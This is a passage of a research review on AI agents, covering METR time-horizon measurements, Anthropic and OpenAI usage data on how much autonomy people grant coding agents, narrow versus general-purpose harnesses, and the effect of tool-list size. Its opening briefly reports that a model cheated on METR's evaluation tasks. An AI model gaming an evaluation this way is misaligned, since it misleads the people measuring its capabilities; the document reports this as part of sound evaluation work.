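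METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the harness may have contributed to the cheating.

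By September, METR was using a few much harder tasks for some of its work. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 for Anthropic, it used five of them, including a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments and a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

METR's next update, published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, writes that OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length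 of tasks the best models can complete keeps doubling about every 3.6 months.

The models did worse on METR tasks that required judgement. In one, they had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Software can't check the answers, so such tasks may be a better measure of how far people can leave an agent alone on open-ended work. But the tasks are slow to grade and hard to place on a scale of human hours.

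### Records of use

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured what people let agents do. In Claude Code, it timed each "turn", from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

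People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. Claude Code asks its user to approve each action by default, but users can turn on automatic approval for everything. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, although people who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start.

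The agent also limits its own autonomy by stopping to ask. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stops itself more often than people interrupt it. It stops most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops are to get approval before an action. People interrupt most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and that some of its questions may be unnecessary.

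Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the ratings over groups of similar calls. Routine checks on the health of computer systems scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real work.

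Anthropic estimates that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It also estimates that 73% had a person involved in some way and that only 0.8% were irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures for human involvement are probably lower, because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. But a customer may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

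### Who makes the decisions?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the person or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

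Each message from a user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. The number was about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. By this measure, a typical session is closest to Feng and colleagues' "collaborator" level, where the user helps shape the plan. But the user may also have turned on automatic approval, and then the session, like the general-purpose expense agent, would fit no single level.

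The agent also did more per message for users who knew the subject. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who had never programmed could still count as an expert when asking for a script to reconcile accounts. A novice's message led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. This pattern held within each kind of work and after Anthropic controlled for the task's value, the user's occupation and the model family.

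Success also varied with expertise. Anthropic counted a session as a "verified success" if the person seemed to have got what they wanted and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Anthropic compared similar kinds of work in the same month, but novices may still have asked for things in ways that were harder to satisfy or verify. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which are a substantial share of activity and presumably the most autonomous.

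### Do people give agents less freedom than they could handle?

Anthropic concludes from its February data that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. In the terms used earlier, granted autonomy is below sustainable autonomy. If this is right, a company could make its agents more independent by changing its settings and habits, without waiting for a better model.

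The longest turns grew smoothly in length across model releases, which suggests that capability wasn't the only cause. This growth doesn't show that the extra freedom produced good work. Anthropic lists growing trust among experienced users, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product itself, which are changes to the harness, as possible causes. The chart shows a seven-day average, though, which would spread any sudden jump over a week.

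The longest turns stopped lengthening in mid-January and became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people came back from holiday with more tightly defined work instead of hobby projects. The newsletter Latent Space observed that the turns lengthened again with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which looks more like an effect of the model. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable throughout, so the whole trend comes from a very small share of turns.

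The evidence from Anthropic's staff is better because it includes results. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But new Claude models came out in that period, so sustainable autonomy was probably rising along with actual autonomy, and the figures don't show which rose faster. Claude also judged which tasks were challenging and which sessions succeeded.

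Anthropic also compares its data with METR's, noting that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, while the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. It cautions that the two aren't directly comparable. The gap may be much smaller than it looks. If an agent works five times faster than a person, it would finish a five-hour task in about an hour. Few users would accept a 50% failure rate, and if the 80% horizon is five times shorter, as Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models, the agent would finish a task at that horizon in about 12 minutes. By these rough numbers, the longest turns could run longer than the model can work reliably, while the median turn, at 45 seconds, would still be far shorter.

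By contrast, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggests that agents are still well short of handling the week-long tasks that METR's tests suggest they can. It estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks of OpenAI's researchers on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose quickly, from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

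In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses this data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which has published similar data. He has already adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmark scores are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one.

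Some of this gap arises because METR measures task length by timing people who are new to a project. Naam accepts this but estimates that it explains a factor of at most about ten, which leaves a large difference unexplained. Untidy tasks probably account for much of the rest. OpenAI also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks became harder, the success rate would understate the models' progress.

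At the same time, OpenAI's researchers are giving agents more freedom. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian-language report on the same data, puts agent work per researcher at 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" a day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over 10% ran at least 16. Nobody can closely watch 16 agents, so they must be accepting quite a lot of failed work and checking the results afterwards.

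An overhang therefore seems likely for a user who approves every edit in a well-tested program, where mistakes are easy to find and undo. The evidence for an overhang across all kinds of work is much weaker. There may not be a single amount of autonomy that a model "can handle", because Anthropic's later study suggests that the same models can do more on their own for someone who knows what to ask for.

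### Measuring scope

The simplest way to measure scope is to count how often people use agents in each field. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February sample. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent. The sample probably overstates software's share because it counts calls rather than agents, and a coding agent may edit the same files dozens of times to finish one job.

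The later study sorted Claude Code sessions into nine kinds of work and found that use had become broader. Between October and April, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data rose from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were in management, sales and law, though Anthropic could infer an occupation in only about 70% of sessions.

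Counts like these measure the work people choose to give agents, which may leave out work that agents do well and include work they do badly. To find out how broad an agent's abilities are, researchers have to test it in many fields. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark that covers 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money and left out others, such as government and insurance, so the result doesn't show how agents do across the whole economy. A single average doesn't show breadth either, since a model could reach 12% by doing fairly well in two fields and failing in the rest.

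Separate results for each kind of work are more useful. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, 72% of technical questions, 35% of training run launches, 29% of tasks building training and evaluation environments, and 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run its models. By Morris and colleagues' definition of generality, these agents would cover two of the five kinds of work at a target success rate of 70%, and all five at 25%. METR has found similar variation across fields, where time horizons grow at similar rates but differ widely in length. It expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

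Counting tools works no better for the AutoGen applications than for the expense agents, because eight of the ten could run any code, and that ability would appear on a list as a single tool. Anthropic's method rates each call according to what the agent was doing, which avoids this problem. For example, it can distinguish a shell command that lists files from one that deletes them.

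## Do narrow agents do better than general-purpose ones?

When two agents run on the same model, the narrower one usually does better on the tasks it was built for. Its advantage ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 percentage points, and since late 2025 general-purpose agents have sometimes done better. The result depends heavily on how good the general-purpose agent is and on which part of the narrow agent is specialized.

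### Narrow models, harnesses and tasks

Developers train a narrow model for a particular field, such as penetration testing, in which security experts attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents for this work. It lists Cipher, a small model trained on 300 write-ups of hacking exercises, which matched a general model ten times its size.

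A narrow harness has tools, instructions and checks for one kind of work, but the model inside it may be general-purpose. SWE-agent, for example, is a software-repair harness that gives the model a special interface for reading and editing code.

A task is narrow when people limit what they ask for. The company could use the general-purpose version of its expense-claims agent only for taxi receipts. The agent would then be doing narrow work with a broad harness.

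Most published comparisons use the same general model and tasks throughout and change the harness. Their results can help a company judge whether a specialised harness is worth building, but not whether a specialised model is worth training.

### How specialisation helps

He and colleagues found four techniques that recur in narrow penetration-testing systems: limiting the model's actions, supplying expert knowledge, keeping a formal record of the situation, and checking results in ways that suit the task. An agent that handles expense claims could use all four.

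An agent with fewer available actions has fewer ways to go wrong. The narrow version of the expense agent can request only three tools, while the general-purpose version can type any command into a shell. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Agentless* that agents with a large choice of actions easily become confused and explore in unhelpful directions, often with few checks on whether a step makes sense. An agent may also take 30 or 40 turns on one problem, which makes it hard for a developer to find where it went wrong.

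Expert knowledge matters most where a model's usual habits don't suit the task. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang et al., 2025) tested models on spatial biology, which measures gene activity at different places in a tissue sample. Analysts normally discard cells in which they detect very few genes. But some spatial methods detect few genes in any cell, so a reasonable cut-off for those methods is between 5 and 20 genes. Six of the seven models typically used 100 or 200, which is closer to normal for a more familiar kind of experiment. A narrow harness could state the right range in its prompt.

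A formal record stores the important facts separately, so the model doesn't have to find them in a long history. For the expense agent, it might have fields for the total, the policy limit and whether the agent has filed the claim.

A fixed workflow restricts the model further, because the harness also sets the order of the steps. If the expense harness always read the receipt, then looked up the policy, then filed the claim, the model could never file a claim without the policy in its prompt.

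A narrow agent's harness can have specialised checks because it deals with only one kind of result. Every expense claim has a total, so the filing tool can compare that total with the receipt. A harness for all kinds of office work can't have a rule like that for every job, so it has to rely more on general checks, such as asking the employee for approval.

### What specialisation costs

A narrow agent works badly or not at all outside its intended task. If a hotel hasn't sent an invoice, the general-purpose expense agent can email the hotel, while the narrow one can only reject the claim or pass it to a person. He et al. found that the gains from narrow penetration-testing systems are also largely limited to small classes of task.

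A narrow harness also needs upkeep. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, a project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks. While preparing the tests, the researchers found that developers often write support for particular models into an agent's code, and that a single change to OpenAI's interface broke several harnesses. General-purpose harnesses can break in the same way, but a company with ten narrow agents has ten harnesses to repair. Expert knowledge in a prompt can also go out of date. If the instructions include the €50 limit for taxis, they will be wrong as soon as the company changes the limit.

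### Agentless: a fixed workflow that beat freer agents

In 2024, many developers were building software-repair agents that could choose their own steps. To find out whether this freedom was useful, Xia and colleagues built Agentless, a system in which the model never chooses the next step or operates a tool. They tested it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems that users had reported in open-source programs.

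Agentless has three stages:

1. *Finding the fault.* The harness shows the model the problem report and a list of the program's files, and the model picks the suspicious ones. It then sees an outline of those files, picks the relevant parts, and finally reads the code of those parts to choose where to edit.
2. *Repair.* The model writes 40 candidate repairs for each problem.
3. *Validation.* The harness runs the program's existing tests, and a new test that the model wrote to reproduce the fault. It drops the repairs that do worse and submits the one that occurs most often among the rest.

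Using OpenAI's GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32% of the problems at an average cost of $0.70 each. SWE-agent solved 18% with the same model, at $2.53 each. Agentless had the best result of any system whose code was public, though eight closed commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%.

This was good evidence that a simple workflow could compete with much more complicated agents, but weaker evidence that giving an agent more freedom makes it perform worse. AutoCodeRover-v2, an open agent that also used GPT-4o, solved 92 problems, compared with 96 for Agentless. Agentless also wrote 40 repairs for each problem and chose among them, so some of its advantage may have come from repeated attempts rather than the fixed order of steps.

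Agentless's checks were unreliable. The model wrote a test that reproduced the fault for 213 of the 300 problems, but only 94 of those tests passed when run on the correctly repaired code. *PatchPilot* (2025), a paper on another repair system, points out that Agentless's fixed workflow can't return to the earlier stages to look for the fault elsewhere if every candidate repair fails validation.

Xia and colleagues based their case on the limits of models at the time, such as their poor ability to ignore misleading information. Models have improved greatly since. On 1 September 2026, the top three entries on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard for a different selection of SWE-bench problems, each solved 96–97% of the problems. All three ran in Mini-SWE-agent, a small harness in which the model chooses its own shell commands. The leaderboard doesn't show how the same models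 would do with a fixed workflow, so it can't prove that letting the model choose its own steps is now better, but it does show that a model no longer needs a fixed workflow to do very well on this kind of task.

Researchers also use Agentless to train models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trains and tests a model on software repair in a simplified version of it. Because the harness handles the planning, the training can focus on writing the repair.

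### The same model in narrow and broad settings

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, tested ten models on the same tasks in two settings to measure how breadth affects performance. Their benchmark, General AgentBench, has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks. In the domain setting, the model gets only the tools for the task's field. In the general setting, it gets the tools for every field and has to work out from the request which ones it needs.

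The models' average scores were between 7% and 31% lower in the general setting. These are relative drops. GPT-5 went from 60.9% to 47.1%, which is about 14 points, or 22.7% of its original score. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest drop, from 48.4% to 45.0%. The two models had very different results on individual benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Sonnet 4.5, domain | Sonnet 4.5, general | GPT-5, domain | GPT-5, general |
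|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 16.2% | 23.1% | 45.0% | 27.4% |
| WebVoyager (using websites) | 45.0% | 56.9% | 76.4% | 61.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55.0% | 54.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| Terminal-Bench (work in a shell) | 45.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 41.3% |
| MathHay (mathematical reasoning) | 32.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 49.0% | 48.0% | 60.0% | 32.0% |
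| MCP-Bench (using many outside tools) | 96.1% | 72.9% | 95.9% | 59.1% |

A plain average of these seven scores would put Sonnet's drop below 1% and GPT-5's at about 25%, so the exact averages seem to depend on how Li and colleagues weighted the benchmarks. With either calculation, breadth lowered GPT-5's score far more than Sonnet's.

Some models searched better in the general setting. Li and colleagues read the records of these runs and found that the models were using tools from other fields. In one task, an agent with only web search tools made six rounds of queries and found the right AI model on the site Hugging Face, but learned little about it. The agent with all the tools used one that searches Hugging Face directly and retrieved a full description. A broad agent can therefore do better even on a narrow task if its extra tools suit that task.

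The larger losses may come partly from having so many tools. But the general setting kept every field's own tools, so it doesn't show how an agent performs without them.

HAL's comparisons come closer to showing this. Kapoor and colleagues wrote a generalist harness that uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts for every benchmark, and compared it with specialised harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small set of software repairs, the specialised SWE-agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published results by running the research code, the specialised CORE-Agent won 9 of 12. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

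Some of the gaps were very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HAL's results on the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and the gap for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini was nearly 48 points.

Having more tools probably didn't cause gaps this large by itself. In General AgentBench, Sonnet lost only one point on software repair and GPT-5 lost four, even though both had many irrelevant tools. The two studies used different samples and harnesses, so their figures aren't directly comparable. But the lack of SWE-agent's code-editing interface, or some other weakness of HAL's generalist, seems to have mattered much more than a wide choice of tools.

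A specialised harness can also be fitted too closely to a benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues planned a third comparison, on airline customer service, but had to discard the specialised agent's results because some of the worked examples in its prompt came from the benchmark. They discovered this only when they examined the logs, after paying for the runs.

### A biology harness against a coding harness

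Workman and colleagues compared three harnesses around the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. One was a basic harness, one was Claude Code, and one was Latch, a specialised harness for biological data. SpatialBench has 146 problems from real spatial biology projects, each with a rule that lets software score the answer. They ran every problem three times. The table gives the overall results and those for five of the seven kinds of analysis:

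| Kind of analysis | Basic harness | Claude Code | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 38.4% | 48.1% | 61.7% |
| Quality control (removing bad data) | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% |
| Identifying types of cell | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% |
| Comparing gene activity between groups | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% |
| Grouping similar cells | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Analysing positions in the tissue | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% |

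Latch scored 13.6 points higher than Claude Code overall, whereas Opus 4.5 scored only three points higher than the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 when both ran in Claude Code. The 95% confidence intervals for Latch's and Claude Code's overall scores only just touch, at 55.3%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The intervals for individual kinds of analysis are much wider and often overlap.

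Claude Code came close to Latch at grouping similar cells, which involves a lot of programming. It was far behind on quality control, which requires knowing things like the right cut-off for the number of genes. This fits the idea that a good general-purpose harness can handle the programming, while a specialised one adds expert knowledge. But the comparison changes the whole harness at once, so it can't confirm this.

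Workman and colleagues wrote the SpatialBench problems and also work at LatchBio, the company that makes the Latch harness. They intend SpatialBench to guide agent development, so Latch may suit these problems better than it would suit another laboratory's data. The result would be more convincing if people with no stake in Latch repeated the comparison on problems its developers had never seen.

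### Some weaker comparisons

*AgentSLABench* (Madiraju and Madiraju, 2026) reports a much more extreme result. Its specialised agent for online shopping succeeded every time, while all five general baselines failed every time. The baselines included ReAct, a well-known method that alternates reasoning with actions, and an agent that chose actions at random. All five baselines also scored 0% on replacing out-of-stock products, writing code and planning travel, where the specialised agents scored 67–83%. On the fifth task, answering factual questions, the agent labelled "specialised" was ReAct, one of the general baselines.

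The comparison probably wasn't fair to the general agents. Madiraju and Madiraju explain that they coded knowledge of the product catalogues, the travel constraints and the correct form of tool calls into the specialised agents, while the baselines lacked it. The shopping result may therefore show only that an agent needs to know which products are available and how to buy them.

The general baselines also scored 0% on tasks such as writing database queries and finding bugs. General models can do at least some of this work, so a score of 0% suggests a problem with the test. The specialised agent for replacing products typically took 142 milliseconds, which leaves little time for a language model to generate anything, so ordinary code may have handled most of that task.

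The sample was very small, with only three runs for each combination of agent and task. The 95% confidence intervals for three of the specialised agents run from 0% to 100%. The paper is also inconsistent about travel planning, with a success rate of 100% in the abstract and 83.3% in the results.

Penetration testing has the opposite problem, with many serious systems but few fair comparisons. He and colleagues classify 11 of the 81 papers they review as domain-specific frameworks, but their developers test them on different benchmarks, so the gains are hard to compare. Most benchmarks record only success or failure. He and colleagues warn that such scores don't show whether an agent has real skill or just suits the benchmark, and that exercises in the style of hacking competitions tend to overstate how well agents would do against real systems.

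### When the general-purpose agent wins

On CORE-Bench Hard, a specialised agent also beat a generalist one at first, but a later run with Claude Code beat both. HAL's results page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* shows a score of 42.2% in CORE-Agent, the specialised agent, and 33.3% in the generalist harness. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in an updated harness that uses Claude Code, where it scored 77.8%, according to HAL's page for *Claude Code*, and cost $87, compared with $169 for CORE-Agent.

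Kapoor's team checked the result and corrected some grading errors by hand, which raised the score further. Kapoor announced the result in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. A harness that people use for all kinds of programming had scored far higher than a specialised one from the project that created the benchmark.

A second model, Sonnet 4.5, showed the same pattern. It scored 62.2% in Claude Code. HAL's page for *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*, the same model with more reasoning, lists 44.4% in CORE-Agent and 28.9% in the generalist harness. CORE-Agent, the specialised harness, beat one general-purpose harness and lost to another. Comparing it with a single generalist, as HAL's original tests did, isn't enough to determine whether specialisation helps.

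Claude Code may have done so well partly because the task suits it. To reproduce a paper's results, an agent has to read code, install software, run programs and fix errors, all routine work for a coding agent. The quality control problems in SpatialBench suggest that Claude Code isn't equally good at every kind of work. The harness alone wasn't enough either, since the older Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in Claude Code.

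Developers may also call an agent general-purpose but adjust it for each benchmark. Carlini updated the harness for CORE-Bench, so his result doesn't show how Claude Code would have done without changes. A stricter test is to run one agent, unchanged, in many environments. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) does this with an agent based on Codex. It also describes Exgentic, a study in which Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks without customising the agents for each.

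The company with the expense agent could combine the two versions by giving the general-purpose one the receipt reader, the policy lookup and the filing tool, and keeping the check that compares totals. Sonnet's results in General AgentBench suggest that some models would perform almost as well with a shell and a browser added, while GPT-5's customer service score suggests that others would do much worse, so the company would have to test its own model on its own expense claims.

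## Does giving an agent more tools widen what it can do?

The narrow version of the expense-claims agent can't process a hotel bill in dollars because none of its three tools converts currencies. If the company adds a converter, the agent can at least attempt the claim. The converter improves the agent's coverage, which is whether it has a tool that can do the job. The agent also depends on selection, which is whether the model requests the right tool when the job comes up. An extra tool can't reduce coverage, but it can make selection worse.

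Large systems add a step in between, because their harness shows the model only some of the available tools. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, therefore multiply two probabilities:

$$P(\text{right tool chosen}) = P(\text{tool shown}) \times P(\text{tool chosen} \mid \text{tool shown})$$

Showing more tools raises the first factor and tends to lower the second. The agent must also give the tool the right inputs, which this formula leaves out.

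### When extra tools help

Some agents operate a computer as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) gave such agents 158 extra tools for seven common applications. The tools use MCP (the Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. Installing an extension in a code editor takes at least four steps on the screen, but only one tool call. At every step, the model could use either a tool or the screen.

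Adding tools raised the success rate of OpenAI's o3 from 8.3% to 20.4% with a limit of 15 steps per task. Claude 4 Sonnet, with a limit of 50, improved only from 40.1% to 43.3%. The step limits may partly explain why o3 gained more, since a tool that replaces four clicks helps most when few steps are allowed. On tasks that called for four rounds of tool use, Sonnet solved none with only the screen and 16.7% with the tools.

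Even so, the agents often didn't use tools well. Jia and colleagues counted how often an agent succeeded while using a tool where it helped and doing without one where it didn't. The best result was 36.3%. They also report that agents struggle to pick the right tool from a full list.

The quality of the tools matters at least as much as their number. Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool Illusion*, tested three sets of tools for agents that use websites, each set in its own harness. The table shows success rates without and then with the tools on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites such as a shop and a forum.

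| Who wrote the tools | Tools per site | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 437 | 36.5% → 49.9% | 19.3% → 38.9% | 10.1% → 22.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88 | 39.2% → 37.4% | 26.0% → 27.3% | 11.0% → 13.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8 | 52.9% → 50.9% | 46.2% → 46.0% | 24.4% → 28.6% |

The largest set helped the most. Its tools connect directly to the websites' own systems and cover most of what the sites can do. Model-written tools mainly helped models weaker than the one that wrote them. Many of the tools GPT-4o wrote went unused because they combined a long series of steps for one specific purpose, such as searching for a product and marking it as on sale.

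But all five models that Lou and colleagues tested did better in the third harness with no extra tools than in the first harness with all 437. The human-written tools may therefore have mostly made up for the first harness's weaker way of browsing.

### How a long list does harm

The harness normally puts a description of every tool into every prompt. Repantis and colleagues estimate about 200 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) per description, so the descriptions of 100 tools take up 20,000 tokens before the model reaches the user's request. The model has to process them again in every round of the loop. A long list also leaves less of the context window for the work.

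Similar tools also make it harder for an agent to choose the right ones. Gillespie and Perry (2026), in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, studied an office assistant with 584 tools, including several for email, several for improving text and several for tracking projects. For each request, they gave GPT-5.4 a list of 20 tools that included every suitable one, with the rest chosen at random. Although the list stayed the same length, the model's score fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the catalogue grew from 51 tools to 584. The score fell partly because a larger catalogue has more suitable tools for each request, and the model was penalized for leaving any out. The model also chose more unsuitable tools.

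Finally, if the harness shows the model only a shortlist of tools, it may leave out the right one, and a better model can't fix that because it never sees the tool. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ToolBottleneckBench*, tested two ways of choosing 16 tools from a catalogue of 2,048. With simple word matching, the shortlist included the tools needed for a task only 19.4% of the time. Choosing the right outside service first, and then ranking that service's tools, raised this to 77.8%.

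### What happens as the number of tools grows

In early tests, models did worse when given more tools. According to Gillespie and Perry, Kate and colleagues (2025) tested models with 49 to 741 tools and found that performance dropped by 7% to 85%. *RAG-MCP* (Gan and Sun, 2025) tested from one tool to 11,100 and, according to Repantis and colleagues, found that performance clearly declined. The drops in the first study vary so widely that the number of tools can't be the only factor.

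Gillespie and Perry's own test scored GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with F1, which falls both when a model picks unsuitable tools and when it misses suitable ones. For requests that named the tool, such as "send a Gmail", the models stayed above 90% at every catalogue size. For requests such as "email the team about Monday's deadline", GPT-5.4 fell from 58.2% with 51 tools to 42.1% with 584, and Sonnet fell from 66.3% to 45.9%. The models' main error was missing suitable tools, and they often sent specific requests to general-purpose assistants in the catalogue. The test covered only the choice of tool, so it doesn't show how many whole tasks would have failed.

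Training can reverse the effect. In *TimeART*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B, a small open model, up to 21 tools for answering questions about data recorded over time, such as temperatures. They then trained a copy of the model on about 100,000 worked examples of tool use. The training included predicting what a tool would return.

| Tools available | Untrained model | Trained model |
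|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43.5% | 48.5% |
| 10 | 42.1% | 53.7% |
| 15 | 39.8% | 55.2% |
| 21 | 40.3% | 57.1% |

Without tools, the untrained model averaged about 35% on the same kinds of question. The first five tools therefore raised its average by more than eight points, and the other 16 lowered it by about three. Every addition helped the trained model. Two people who checked 200 records of the agents' work judged that the trained model chose a suitable tool 84.7% of the time and the untrained model 62.3%, even though the untrained model had worked examples in its prompt. Both models had the same coverage, so the untrained model was failing to use some of it.

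### Do recent models pay only in tokens?

Xu and colleagues ran 21 models on invented office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. They kept each task the same and lengthened the tool list from 8 to 128. On average, success fell by 12.3 points when the harness removed the irrelevant tools after the first correct call, and by 17.5 points when the full list stayed in place.

Much of the loss came from a harness setting that limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which for many models included the reasoning they generate before acting. With 128 tools to consider, some models reached the limit and the run ended. Of the 411 runs that ended this way with the long list, 391 had not yet made a tool call. An ordinary grader would have recorded them as failures to select the right tool.

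Xu and colleagues raised the token limit to 16,384 for the six models that hit it most often, and the loss from the longer list shrank from 43.7 points to 2.7. An earlier attempt with a limit of 4,096 had made little difference because the models still ran out of tokens.

The table gives the change in success from 8 tools to 128 for some of the models, all with the 1,024-token limit.

| Model | List narrows after first correct call | Full list throughout | Runs that hit the limit |
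|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | +1.4 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +2.8 | −16.7 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −18.1 | −20.8 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −52.1 | −50.0 | 67.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | −53.5 | −59.7 | 56.2% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol lost nothing, and Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost at most about two points in either condition. But GPT-5.6 Luna lost 16.7 points when the full list stayed in place, although it never hit the response limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also lost a lot and almost never hit the limit. The limit therefore explains most of the loss for some models and very little for others.

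Xu and colleagues also ran 12 of the models on ToolSandbox, an existing benchmark with its own scoring rules. Success was 2.9 points lower (interval −7.0 to 0.5) when the models were shown all the tools instead of only those the benchmark's designers had chosen for each task. Each task also took about 17,000 more tokens and almost one more request to the model. The increase in tokens and requests is clear, but there may be no effect on success or a loss of several points.

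For the best recent models, the main drawback of a long tool list seems to be the extra tokens it uses, at least when the right tool is easy to identify. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, every tool's description gave its workspace, region and collection, and the prompt told the model to match these to the request. Real catalogues rarely label their tools so clearly. The losses on vague requests in Gillespie and Perry's test come from older models, and Xu and colleagues' results can't show whether the newest ones would avoid them. A long list can still greatly reduce the accuracy of the smaller, cheaper models that many companies use.

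### Showing the model fewer tools

A harness can search the catalogue and pass on only the tools that seem relevant. Gillespie and Perry tested several ways of doing this with GPT-5.4 and all 584 tools:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Show all 584 tools | 42.1% |
| Match words in the request and the descriptions, show 20 | 32.8% |
| A model first picks an assistant, then one of its tools | 47.9% |
| OpenAI's own tool search | 50.3% |
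| Match by meaning, show 20 | 52.5% |

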